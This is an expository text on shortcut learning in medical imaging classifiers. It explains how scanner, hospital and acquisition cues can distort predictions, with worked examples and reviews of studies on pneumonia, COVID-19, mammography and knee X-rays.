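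The condition is also strict, because an invariant classifier can use only information that changes in acquisition don't affect. Suppose hairline scars are visible with one detector and blurred with another. A classifier invariant across the two must ignore the scars even on the better detector. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor can discard information that would have been useful in every setting. A hospital can therefore reasonably demand exact invariance only across settings that all show the disease. Where a setting hides the disease, the score should move back towards the rate of disease expected before seeing the image.

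Ordinary data allow a weaker check. When the disease causes the image, Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant score must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ A | D,

which means that the score is statistically independent of the acquisition once the disease status is known. Diseased patients should have the same spread of scores on both scanners, and so should healthy patients. The spread over all patients together need not match, because one scanner may serve sicker people. The realignment method that Roschewitz and colleagues proposed for mammography does match the overall spread, which is why it goes wrong when cancer becomes more common.

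Veitch and colleagues tested both versions of the penalty on product reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial cue. Penalising differences within each label during training cut the share of predictions that changed with the cue to 1.4%. When they penalised overall differences instead, the share fell no lower than 2.8%, and strong penalties of that kind badly reduced accuracy.

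A classifier can pass the group check and still be unstable. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.3 and 0.7 on one scanner and 0.7 and 0.3 on the other. The spread of scores is identical, but both patients' classifications change at a threshold of 0.5. A stable classifier can also fail the check. Among people with pneumonia, the most severe cases are more likely to be imaged in bed, and their lungs look worse, so their scores should be higher. Severity here is a common cause of how the image is taken and what it shows, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in such cases. Comparing images of the same patient taken under different conditions avoids both problems.

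### Measuring how far the output moves

Suppose n patients each have a score sᵢ under the original acquisition and sᵢ′ under the new one, with a threshold t.

- The mean score change is the average of sᵢ′ − sᵢ. The mean absolute change ignores the sign, so rises and falls do not cancel.
- The flip rate is, as before, the share of calls that change, which here means that sᵢ and sᵢ′ fall on opposite sides of t.
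- The change in AUROC is the AUROC of the new scores minus that of the original ones.

A small invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two diseased patients score 0.8 and 0.6, two healthy patients score 0.4 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Effect of the new acquisition | Mean change | Mean absolute change | Flip rate | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 25% | 0 |
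| Every score moves halfway to 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 0 |
| The diseased patient's 0.6 and the healthy patient's 0.4 change places | 0 | 0.10 | 50% | −0.25 |

The mean change would not detect the swap, and AUROC, as in the screening example, does not detect the uniform rise. When every score moves halfway to 0.5, the classifier becomes much less certain about everyone, but only the mean absolute change shows this. The flip rate is closest to what patients experience, but it counts both healthy people newly called positive and sick people newly missed, so testers should report it separately for the two groups.

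### When the scanner becomes evidence

Suppose half of the patients in a training collection have the disease. Staff use a bedside scanner for 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones, and a fixed scanner for the rest. One patient's image shows a faint shadow that is twice as common in diseased people as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of each piece of evidence, provided the pieces are independent among the diseased and among the healthy:

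- on the bedside scanner, 1 × 2 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 8, a probability of 0.89
- on the fixed scanner, 1 × 2 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.5, a probability of 0.33
- with the scanner ignored, 1 × 2 = 2, a probability of 0.67.

The same lungs therefore score 0.89 or 0.33 depending on the machine. Ordinary training, even when it works correctly, pushes a network towards exactly these scores, because cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the true share of diseased patients among images that look alike.

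The effect across a whole hospital is worse than one patient's scores suggest. Suppose the shadow appears in two thirds of diseased patients and one third of healthy ones, so that its absence counts 2 to 1 against disease. A patient without the shadow still scores 0.67 on the bedside scanner. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels all bedside patients positive and all others negative, so the shadow never changes the result. Switching scanners would reverse the result for every patient. Yet sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, better than the 67% that the shadow alone would give.

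The table shows the AUROC after the hospital changes which patients go to which scanner, with no retraining.

| Imaged at the bedside: diseased / healthy | AUROC using shadow and scanner | AUROC using the shadow alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% (as in training) | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The classifier that uses the scanner ranks patients less accurately than the simpler classifier once the scanner carries no information about disease, and does worse than chance once the link between scanner and disease reverses.

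### Three causes of a changed score

When acquisition changes, a classifier's score may change because the network relies on a learned shortcut, but also because the new acquisition hides the disease or produces images unlike any in the training data. Each cause would produce a different pattern of results, so well-chosen experiments can often tell them apart.

If the acquisition hides the disease, as lying flat can hide fluid around the lung, radiologists should also find it harder to see. The classifier's scores for diseased patients should fall towards those for healthy ones, most of all in mild cases, and changing the threshold would not restore the lost separation. Radiologists' performance is an imperfect guide, because a network may be able to use faint detail that people overlook. Training another network on images from the new acquisition provides a second check. If it performs as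 well on those images as the original did on the old ones, the new images must still contain the evidence of disease.

An unfamiliar image can raise or lower a classifier's score. Castro and colleagues point out that a model's performance is not guaranteed on kinds of variation missing from its training data. The change in score should be unrelated to which scanner was paired with which diagnosis in training, and it may differ between networks that looked equally good beforehand. Machine-learning researchers call this last problem underspecification, meaning that the training data allow several solutions whose predictions match on familiar images but differ on new ones.

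A classifier's performance can change between scanners even when it has not learned a scanner shortcut. Stammel and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one manufacturer only, Philips or IDC, so the networks could not learn to associate one make of scanner with pneumonia. They then tested the networks on images from the other manufacturer, with test sets matched by age and by the share of patients with pneumonia. Average precision, a summary of how many flagged cases are real across all thresholds, fell when networks trained on IDC images were tested on Philips images, and rose in the reverse case. Unfamiliar images could explain the fall, but the rise fits better with IDC images showing pneumonia more clearly or with the IDC test set containing easier cases.

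A shortcut should move scores in the direction of the training correlation, and further when that correlation is stronger. In the scanner example, a patient's predicted odds of disease are 16 times as high on the bedside scanner as on the fixed one, with or without the shadow. If staff had used the bedside scanner for 60% of diseased patients and 40% of healthy ones, the patient with the shadow would score 0.75 on the bedside scanner and 0.57 on the fixed one. With 95% and 5%, the scores would be 0.97 and 0.10. If staff had used the bedside scanner equally often for both groups, the two scores would be the same.

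Xing and colleagues found that effusion predictions changed more often with the imaging view when the two were more strongly correlated in the training data. They built ten training sets from ChestX-ray14 in which effusion was more common in the standing PA view than in the AP view, the reverse of what one would expect from bedside imaging. Effusion appeared in 18% of PA images and 10% of AP images in the weakest set, and in 81% and 0.6% in the strongest. They used a generative model to estimate how each test patient's image would have looked in the other view. The share of effusion predictions that changed rose from 11% to 47% as the correlation strengthened, while the AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

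Errors in the generated images may account for some of those changes, but they probably don't explain the rise, because the same generator was used at all ten levels. The starting figure of 11% is harder to interpret because it could reflect such errors, unfamiliar images or the weak correlation that remained even in the mildest set. Xing and colleagues reported how many predictions changed but not in which direction, so their results don't show whether the changes went in the expected direction.

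Another check is to retrain the model on data in which acquisition and diagnosis are not linked, which should largely remove shifts caused by a shortcut. When Xing and colleagues added copies of the training images with the view swapped and the diagnosis unchanged, the share of classifications that changed at the strongest correlation dropped from 59% to 12%. (This experiment used a separate set of untreated networks, which is why the starting figure is 59% and not 47%.) However, the same generator made the training copies and the test images, so part of the gain may have come from training on that generator's output.

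This confusion can also arise with real images. Balancing a dataset often means adding images from a rare scanner, which would also fix instability caused by having too few of them in training. A better experiment keeps the number of images from each scanner fixed and changes only which diagnoses go with which scanner. The instability should then disappear if a shortcut caused it, but remain if the cause was unfamiliarity with the scanner.

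The three causes can also occur together. A portable machine may blur the lungs, produce images unlike those the network was trained on, and be used on sicker patients. A single measured shift then combines these effects, and separating them takes several experiments on the same classifier.

### What a stable score leaves open

A classifier's stability under one change reveals little about its reliance on cues that the change doesn't affect. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on the radiograph. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists the drain among known shortcuts for this diagnosis. A classifier that relied on the drain would give the same score on any scanner, because the tube is visible on all of them, but it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour and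 Fouhey, 2020) suggests that pacemakers could be a similar shortcut for heart failure.

A test can also fail to reveal reliance on an acquisition cue if none of the test images contain it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a network to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They had filtered out a narrow band of fine detail from 95% of the training scans with drusen and 5% of those without. The AUROC was 0.99 on unfiltered test scans. It fell to 0.92 when they filtered half of the test scans regardless of diagnosis, and to 0.74 when they reversed the pairing between filtering and diagnosis.

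Higher accuracy on data from the same source as the training data also cannot show that a network has become invariant. In *Chest X-ray Image Classification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a network to separate causal features from confounding ones, and reported that its average AUROC on ChestX-ray14 rose from 0.812 to 0.857. They trained and tested on the same collection. In the scanner example, the classifier that uses the shortcut has the higher AUROC when it is tested this way.

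In the extreme case, a program gives every patient a score of 0.3. Its mean score change, flip rate and change in AUROC are all zero, but it is useless because its AUROC is 0.5 on every scanner. In practice, when Veitch and colleagues penalised dependence on the unwanted cue too heavily, their network gave the same answer for every input. Stability figures therefore mean little without the corresponding sensitivity and specificity.

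### Is acquisition legitimate evidence?

A classifier may be right to use information about the scanner, because a patient on a bedside machine is more likely to be ill. A good doctor would take that into account. In the worked example, hiding this information from the classifier lowers its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.67.

Jones and Glocker strengthen the objection with a proof about patient attributes such as age or sex, and the argument also applies to scanners. If a cue helps to predict the label in the training data, and the deployment data follow the same distribution, then removing the cue must discard useful information. Removing it can help only if the cue's predictive power is spurious and will disappear in deployment. Requiring invariance therefore makes predictions worse when a hospital's workflow is fixed.

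However, the doctor already knows that the patient is in bed, which in the example is enough to make the odds of disease 4 to 1. If the doctor treats the classifier's 8 to 1 as evidence from the lungs alone and multiplies the two, the result is 32 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. This counts the bedside cue twice, and the correct probability is 0.89. The cue also doesn't help distinguish bedside patients who have the disease from those who don't. On an intensive care ward where everyone has a bedside image, the AUROC is 0.67 with or without the cue, so the hospital-wide figure of 0.85 overstates the classifier's performance there.

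Workflow also changes, and a network cannot detect this. The second and third rows of the table show the resulting harm. If use of the bedside scanner is useful evidence, developers can record it explicitly and use a separate formula to combine it with a score based on the lungs. In the example, the score would contribute odds of 2 to 1, and the formula would multiply them by 4. If staff began to use the bedside scanner equally for everyone, the hospital could change the 4 to a 1 without any retraining.

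The objection still has some force where no doctor interprets the score, such as in software that only decides which images a radiologist reads first. There, moving bedside patients up the queue may be sensible if somebody checks that the pattern still holds. Nobody can determine from data alone which uses are acceptable. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) warns that different sources of bias can look the same in a dataset yet need quite different remedies, and Jones and Glocker conclude that someone who knows the setting has to decide which causal routes a model may use. Even if the scanner predicts well, it should not be one of those routes when doctors will read the score as a finding about the patient's lungs.

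## Comparisons between hospitals: failures on outside images

Researchers usually look for acquisition problems by training a classifier on images from some hospitals and testing it on images from others. An internal test uses new patients from the training hospitals, and an external test uses patients from other hospitals. If the AUROC is much lower in the external test than in the internal one, the classifier may have relied on something specific to the training hospitals.

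Some teams also train a second network to predict which hospital or device produced each image. If it succeeds, the disease classifier could use the same information as a shortcut. This doesn't show that the classifier does so, because the second network was trained for a different task.

### Why an external drop is hard to interpret

Hospitals also differ in their patients, disease severity and labeling practices, and any of these differences can lower the AUROC of a classifier that doesn't rely on a shortcut.

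A classifier's AUROC can differ between two hospitals even if it responds only to pathology and both hospitals make their images in the same way. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the mean is 0 for healthy people, 1 for mild cases and 3 for severe ones. The probability of scoring higher than a random healthy person is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, for a random mild case and 0.98 for a random severe case. If 80% of the sick patients at the first hospital are severe cases, the AUROC there is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.76, or 0.94. If only 20% are severe at the second hospital, the AUROC is 0.80. Labelling errors can also change the AUROC. If one in five positive labels at the first hospital belonged to a healthy person, the AUROC there would be 0.85 instead of 0.94.

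Drops of this size are common in published work. The COVID-19 classifier in *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* had an AUROC of 0.925 internally and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the score, highlighted lung lesions. This is weak evidence that the classifier relied on the lesions, but the drops in AUROC can be explained without assuming it used a shortcut.

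Testing two classifiers on the same outside images helps separate a classifier's weaknesses from the difficulty of the cases. In *Elbow trauma in children*, two classifiers had similar internal AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.975. On the same 120 outside patients, the first classifier's AUROC was 0.916 and the second's was 0.793, and the second's specificity fell from 0.844 to 0.475. Harder cases cannot fully explain the second classifier's larger drop, because both were tested on the same patients. Something the second classifier had learned worked less well on the outside images, but the comparison does not show what it was.

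### Pneumonia at three American hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether such networks work on radiographs from outside hospitals. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% in the NIH images and 1.0% in the Indiana images. The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test images.

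| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Their lower scores at Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals had the best Indiana score of the three, 0.815, but also the largest drop, from 0.931 on the two training hospitals combined. The 0.931 needs explaining, because the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on those hospitals separately.

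This happens because the AUROC measures how often a sick patient is ranked above a healthy one. If the test images had the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH in about 73% of such pairs. Both came from the same hospital in about 25%, and the sick patient came from NIH and the healthy one from Mount Sinai in 2%. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information from the lungs, gets the 73% right and half of the 25%, for an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and obtained 0.861.

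That still does not prove that the combined network used the hospital as a cue. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that Mount Sinai patients are more likely to have pneumonia than NIH patients, yet it scored 0.862 on the mixed set. Most Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so their lungs may have looked worse.

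Another experiment by Zech and colleagues addresses this objection. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on both hospitals together | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
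| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUROC rose whether most of the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai or from NIH, so the networks must have learned which hospital went with pneumonia. If Mount Sinai patients merely looked sicker, the AUROC should have fallen when most of the pneumonia came from NIH. Unfamiliar images cannot explain the pattern either, because every network trained on equal numbers of images from each hospital.

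The Indiana column is weaker evidence because it includes only 39 pneumonia images. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most unbalanced set and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. In the unbalanced sets, almost all the pneumonia images came from one hospital, so they also reflected that hospital's patients and labelling method. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites.

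### What reveals the hospital

Another network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal markers that technologists place beside the patient to show left and right were an obvious clue. But when Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in protocol, processing or file compression would affect the whole image in this way. The hospitals also differed in their patients, whose average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH, and this could have a similar effect.

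The same thing happened inside Mount Sinai, where a network separated bedside images taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues inspected the images and traced this to the equipment. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive lettering. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of machine could have helped to predict it.

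Training a classifier only on a hospital's own images therefore doesn't avoid the problem. However, Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia networks used this cue, and with a difference of eight percentage points, it would be a much weaker cue than the difference between hospitals.

### COVID-19 and shortcuts that also work elsewhere

In 2020, many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. They had often taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the best-known critique, called this "worst-case confounding" in an Allen School (2021) article, because a network can then get every answer right by recognising which collection an image came from.

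DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the usual approach. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, with 112,120 negative images from ChestX-ray14. Their second took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset performed well on new images from it, but on the second they lost half of their predictive performance, presumably measured relative to chance. Networks trained on the Valencian images also did much worse on the first dataset.

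The collection an image came from matched its label perfectly, so shortcuts were still possible, although the shared region had seemed likely to prevent them. The Valencian negatives came from a single hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals in a later period.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Two simpler models did no better, so the size of the network did not explain it. Disease severity was a more plausible explanation, because patients in published figures tend to have visible disease, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests and could include people with clear lungs. The team relabelled the Valencian images, counting only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 as positive, but the drop remained. This check removes patients with no visible disease from the positive group, but it does not match the remaining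 patients for severity.

Editing the images directly gave more specific evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, then compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold in the negative image and cut them to roughly 1/280 of their previous value in the positive one. Nearly all the random patches had far smaller effects. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could respond strongly to markers and positioning, but not how often those cues decided the result.

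Other COVID-19 collections contain cues that are harder to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in contrast and sharpness between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a popular public dataset. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study in which bias between databases persisted even though the networks used only the lung region of each image.

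Good performance on external images can also be misleading. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and whether an image was an AP or a PA view, and the networks could still do both on images from other hospitals. If COVID-19 patients everywhere are more likely to have an AP image, a classifier that uses the view will pass an external test. The team concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared on external images and some of the rest probably relied on shortcuts of this kind, but they did not measure how much. Some of the lost half could also have come from real signs of disease that looked different in the external images.

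### Separating the device from the hospital

A change of hospital usually brings a change of equipment. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, could separate these changes because two hospitals in Cantabria, Spain, used the same model of Fujifilm machine. The second hospital also had a Carestream machine and a General Electric (GE) machine.

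The team trained a network on 300 Fujifilm images from the first hospital, half of them from patients with COVID-19. Every COVID-19 patient had a positive laboratory test and lung changes reported by three radiologists, and every control had an image that three radiologists considered normal. These rules kept the labels consistent and excluded infected people with clear lungs. The team then tested the network on four sets of 94 images, each also half positive.

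| Change from the previous test set | Fall in AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Same Fujifilm model, second hospital | 0.098 (0.045 to 0.154) |
| Carestream machine, second hospital | 0.091 (0.042 to 0.135) |
| GE machine, second hospital | 0.146 (0.111 to 0.171) |

The falls add up to 0.335, which left the network performing at about chance on the GE images. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues attribute the last and largest fall to the response function, which relates the amount of radiation to the stored pixel value. This function is logarithmic on the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear on the GE machine. The team had only resized the images and rescaled their values to run from 0 to 1, which does not turn a linear curve into a logarithmic one. A simple conversion might therefore have recovered some of the loss.

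The last two steps are more useful for studying acquisition, because the hospital, its labelling and its catchment area stayed the same. The patients still differed, and the machines differed in more than one respect. The GE machine, for example, had its own processing as well as its own response function. The 94 Carestream images came from only 44 patients, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty. A hospital that sent patients to whichever X-ray room was free could make a cleaner comparison, since the groups in each room would differ only by chance.

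The falls in performance are better explained by unfamiliar images than by a device shortcut. They are not evidence of a shortcut because this network, like those of Stammel and colleagues, was trained on images from a single make of machine.

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues also grouped the test images by the features in the network's last convolutional layer, which are numbers it computes from each image shortly before the final score. The groups matched the three makes of machine. Fujifilm images from both hospitals fell into the same group, and images of sick and healthy people were mixed together. The result was the same after the team cropped the images to their centre, which removed the metal markers.

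The team infers that the network relied mainly on texture, which differs between machines. That is plausible, but a different contrast curve changes the broad pattern of light and dark as well as the fine texture, and nobody varied the two separately. The features could also differ strongly between machines without affecting the score, if the final layers gave those differences little weight. The near-chance result on the GE images suggests that the differences did affect the score, at least for that machine.

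On the first hospital's Fujifilm images, the network trained on both GE and Fujifilm images had an AUROC 0.080 lower than the network trained only on that hospital's images, and its heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs. The team interprets this as reliance on spurious cues. But each machine contributed equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so the make of machine could not have predicted the diagnosis. The mixed training set also contained 202 Fujifilm images instead of 300, and with so few images, that reduction alone may have lowered the AUROC.

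### Dataset origin in mammography

In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) asked whether adding abnormal mammograms from elsewhere would improve a classifier for the breast screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. The programme's public dataset has 5,997 screening cases, of which 149 are positive. According to *TRUST* (2026), another study using this dataset, the images came from GE machines built between 2008 and 2010. The added cases came from CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film mammograms, and CMMD, a Chinese collection of digital ones. Neither collection has normal screening images, so all the negative examples came from Newfoundland.

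The team prepared every image in the same way. They applied the manufacturer's look-up tables, cropped each image to the breast, blacked out the background along with any lettering, and flipped right breasts to face left. They also rescaled each pixel value *x* to

(*x* − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the darkest and brightest values in that image. They then used a network already trained on mammograms, left its internal numbers unchanged and trained only a final layer.

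| Training images | AUROC on Newfoundland images | Sensitivity at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With CMMD cases | 0.644 | 55% |
| With CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% |

Specificity stayed between 63% and 66%, so the extra cases made the classifier miss more disease without reducing false positives. The differences in AUROC were statistically significant, but the test set held a fifth of the patients, with about 30 positive cases. The statistical test also treated the several images of each woman as independent, which Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues acknowledge makes their p-values somewhat optimistic.

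The team trained another final layer on the same fixed network to identify which dataset each image came from. It was correct for 99.7%, 98.8% and 100% of the images in the three collections. The rescaling aligns only the darkest and brightest points of each image and does not change grain, sharpness or the shape of the contrast curve. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest that film grain, scanning artefacts and each manufacturer's contrast and noise revealed the source, though they did not test these separately.

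Acquisition may not be the only clue to an image's source, because the collections also contain different kinds of patients. An image with a visible tumour is more likely to come from CBIS-DDSM or CMMD than from Newfoundland. A tumour would not help much to distinguish CBIS-DDSM from CMMD, since both consist of abnormal cases, but CBIS-DDSM's scanned film is easy to tell from CMMD's digital images. Comparing two digital screening programmes with similar shares of cancer would be a stricter test.

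The team explains the lower AUROC by saying that the added images drew the classifier towards recognising the source instead of the disease. All the outside images were positive, so this shortcut was available. But another of the team's results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They tested each mixed classifier on sets that included outside positives and Newfoundland negatives. A classifier that treated an outside origin as a sign of disease should have ranked nearly all the outside cases above the negatives. Even if outside cases made up only half of the positives, the AUROC would have been about 0.82. The measured AUROCs were between 0.648 and 0.653.

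A simpler explanation is that outside cases took the place of more relevant Newfoundland ones, since each training batch of 80 images had room for only 20 positives. The final layer would then have learned mainly from larger or more obvious abnormalities, which are a poor guide to the subtle ones found in screening. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of Newfoundland positives in each batch would test this.

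The recognition result matters beyond this one classifier because the team had not trained the underlying network to tell the datasets apart. Many developers now build several classifiers on one ready-made network. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on software for detecting shortcuts, warns that cues encoded in such a network can spread to every classifier built on it.

### Diet from a knee X-ray

A network's success at a task that should be impossible can also show that a dataset contains misleading cues. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a small standard network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 images from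 the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease.

The result is a useful control. Knee anatomy doesn't show whether a patient eats beans, so the network must have used something else that correlates with diet in these data. Medical Independent (2025) names differences in X-ray equipment as one possibility. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could also learn the year in which an X-ray was taken. If eating habits and equipment both vary between clinics, a network can use equipment differences to predict diet.

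Equipment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Men and women differ in both beer consumption and knee size, and body weight could provide a similar link. An implausible prediction therefore shows that the data contain an indirect link to the label, but that link may involve the patient's anatomy as well as image acquisition. Hill and colleagues traced the predictions to several confounding variables and found that they could not simply remove the responsible image features by preprocessing.

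The same control could help interpret a real diagnosis. If a network can predict beer drinking with an AUROC of 0.73, then a similar AUROC for a newly proposed sign of disease in the same images is poor evidence that the sign exists. Researchers would have to compare patients of the same sex, age and weight who had their X-rays on different machines to find out how much of either result comes from acquisition.

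## Simulated acquisition changes and repeated scans of the same object

When researchers compare hospitals, both the patients and the machines differ. Researchers can instead keep the patient fixed and change only how the image is made, either by simulating the change or by scanning the same object more than once. If a classifier's score then changes, differences between patients cannot be the reason. However, the reliability of a simulated test depends on how accurately the simulation models the way a scanner produces an image.

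### The imaging chain as a formula

A simplified description of a chest radiograph has three steps.

1. X-rays cross the patient: P(x, y) = N₀ · exp(−Σᵢ μᵢ tᵢ(x, y)). N₀ is the number of photons (particles of X-ray light) that would reach a pixel if nobody stood in the way. P is the average number that travel straight through the patient to the pixel at position (x, y). Tissue i stops photons at a rate μᵢ per centimetre, and the beam's path through it is tᵢ centimetres long.
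2. The detector records them: R = B ∗ Poisson(P + S) + E. S counts the photons that arrive after bouncing off tissue elsewhere, which adds haze. "Poisson" stands for their random arrival. B is the detector's blur, and the symbol ∗ means that each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood. E is electronic noise, and R is the raw image.
3. Software processes the result: X = c(R) + a · [c(R) − G ∗ c(R)]. The contrast curve c gives each raw value a shade of grey, G makes a blurred copy, and a is the amount of fine detail that edge enhancement adds back. X is the stored image.

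Positioning and tube distance affect the first step, because they determine which tissues each beam crosses and where the shadows fall. *PSSF* (Alzubaidi and Al-Bayaty, 2026) uses the same exponential law to build artificial knee X-rays. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (Highton, Chong and colleagues, 2024) takes μ to be 0.18 per centimetre for water at 120 kilovolts. Soft tissue stops X-rays about as strongly as water does, so an extra millimetre removes about 1.8% of the photons.

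Noise determines whether that faint shadow is visible. A Poisson count with mean N has a standard deviation of √N. If 10,000 photons reach a pixel, the count varies by about 100, or 1%. At half the dose it varies by about 71 in 5,000, or 1.4%. At a quarter of the dose it varies by about 50 in 2,500, or 2%, so the noise in a single pixel is larger than the 1.8% shadow. A mass that covers 400 pixels would still stand out, because averaging 400 independent pixels divides the noise by 20. A hairline scar covers far fewer pixels, so it disappears first as the dose falls.

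Simulating a lower dose requires adding noise as well as darkening the image. Halving the value of a 10,000-photon pixel also halves the standard deviation of its noise, from 100 to 50, so the noise stays at 1% of the mean. A real half-dose exposure would have a standard deviation of about 71. The simulator therefore has to add independent noise with a standard deviation of 50, since √(50² + 50²) ≈ 71. For a fraction α of the original dose, the added noise has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)N), where N is the original photon count.

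El-Zein, Eckert and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Collimated X-Ray Image Simulation Pipeline*, checked part of such a model against a real machine. They X-rayed a dummy chest twice, once with the beam fully open and once with metal plates narrowing it roughly to the lungs, then simulated the plates on the open image. The real and simulated images were almost identical where the beam was unobstructed. They differed more behind the plates, where few photons arrive directly and scatter matters most, because real scatter did not follow the smooth bell shape that the model assumed. A similar error could affect the heart and spine in a simulated chest image, since they also let few photons through.

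Most public datasets contain stored images that have already been processed, which limits what researchers can simulate. A real dose cut adds grain before edge enhancement, which then amplifies it. At an enhancement strength a of 1, the finest grain roughly doubles. Grain that a researcher adds to the stored image isn't amplified this way. Undoing the processing first would require the contrast curve and the enhancement settings, which the file may not record. Files with 8 bits per pixel also have too few shades to represent small changes in grain accurately. On a linear scale, halving the dose raises 1% noise at mid-grey to 1.4%, which is an increase from 1.3 shades to 1.8, or only half a shade.

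### Pixel noise and pixel attacks

Developers often test a network by adding an independent random number to every pixel. This noise largely disappears when they shrink the image. For example, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts 1.4% noise to 0.35%. Averaging does not remove a change in the contrast curve. Highton and colleagues point out that independent noise imitates CT noise especially poorly. A CT slice is reconstructed from beams at many angles, so its noise forms spatial patterns.

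Training with more realistic noise does not always help. Highton and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which a lung nodule classifier trained with physically simulated CT noise did no better on scans with various noise levels than one trained with simple random noise.

In an adversarial attack, an attacker uses the network's parameters to find a small change to the image that moves the score as far as possible without altering any pixel by more than a set limit. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, the attacker chooses 262,144 values separately, whereas a radiographer and the software choose perhaps a dozen settings. A scanner is unlikely to produce the attacker's pattern by accident, and Highton and colleagues consider deliberate attacks unlikely in medical imaging.

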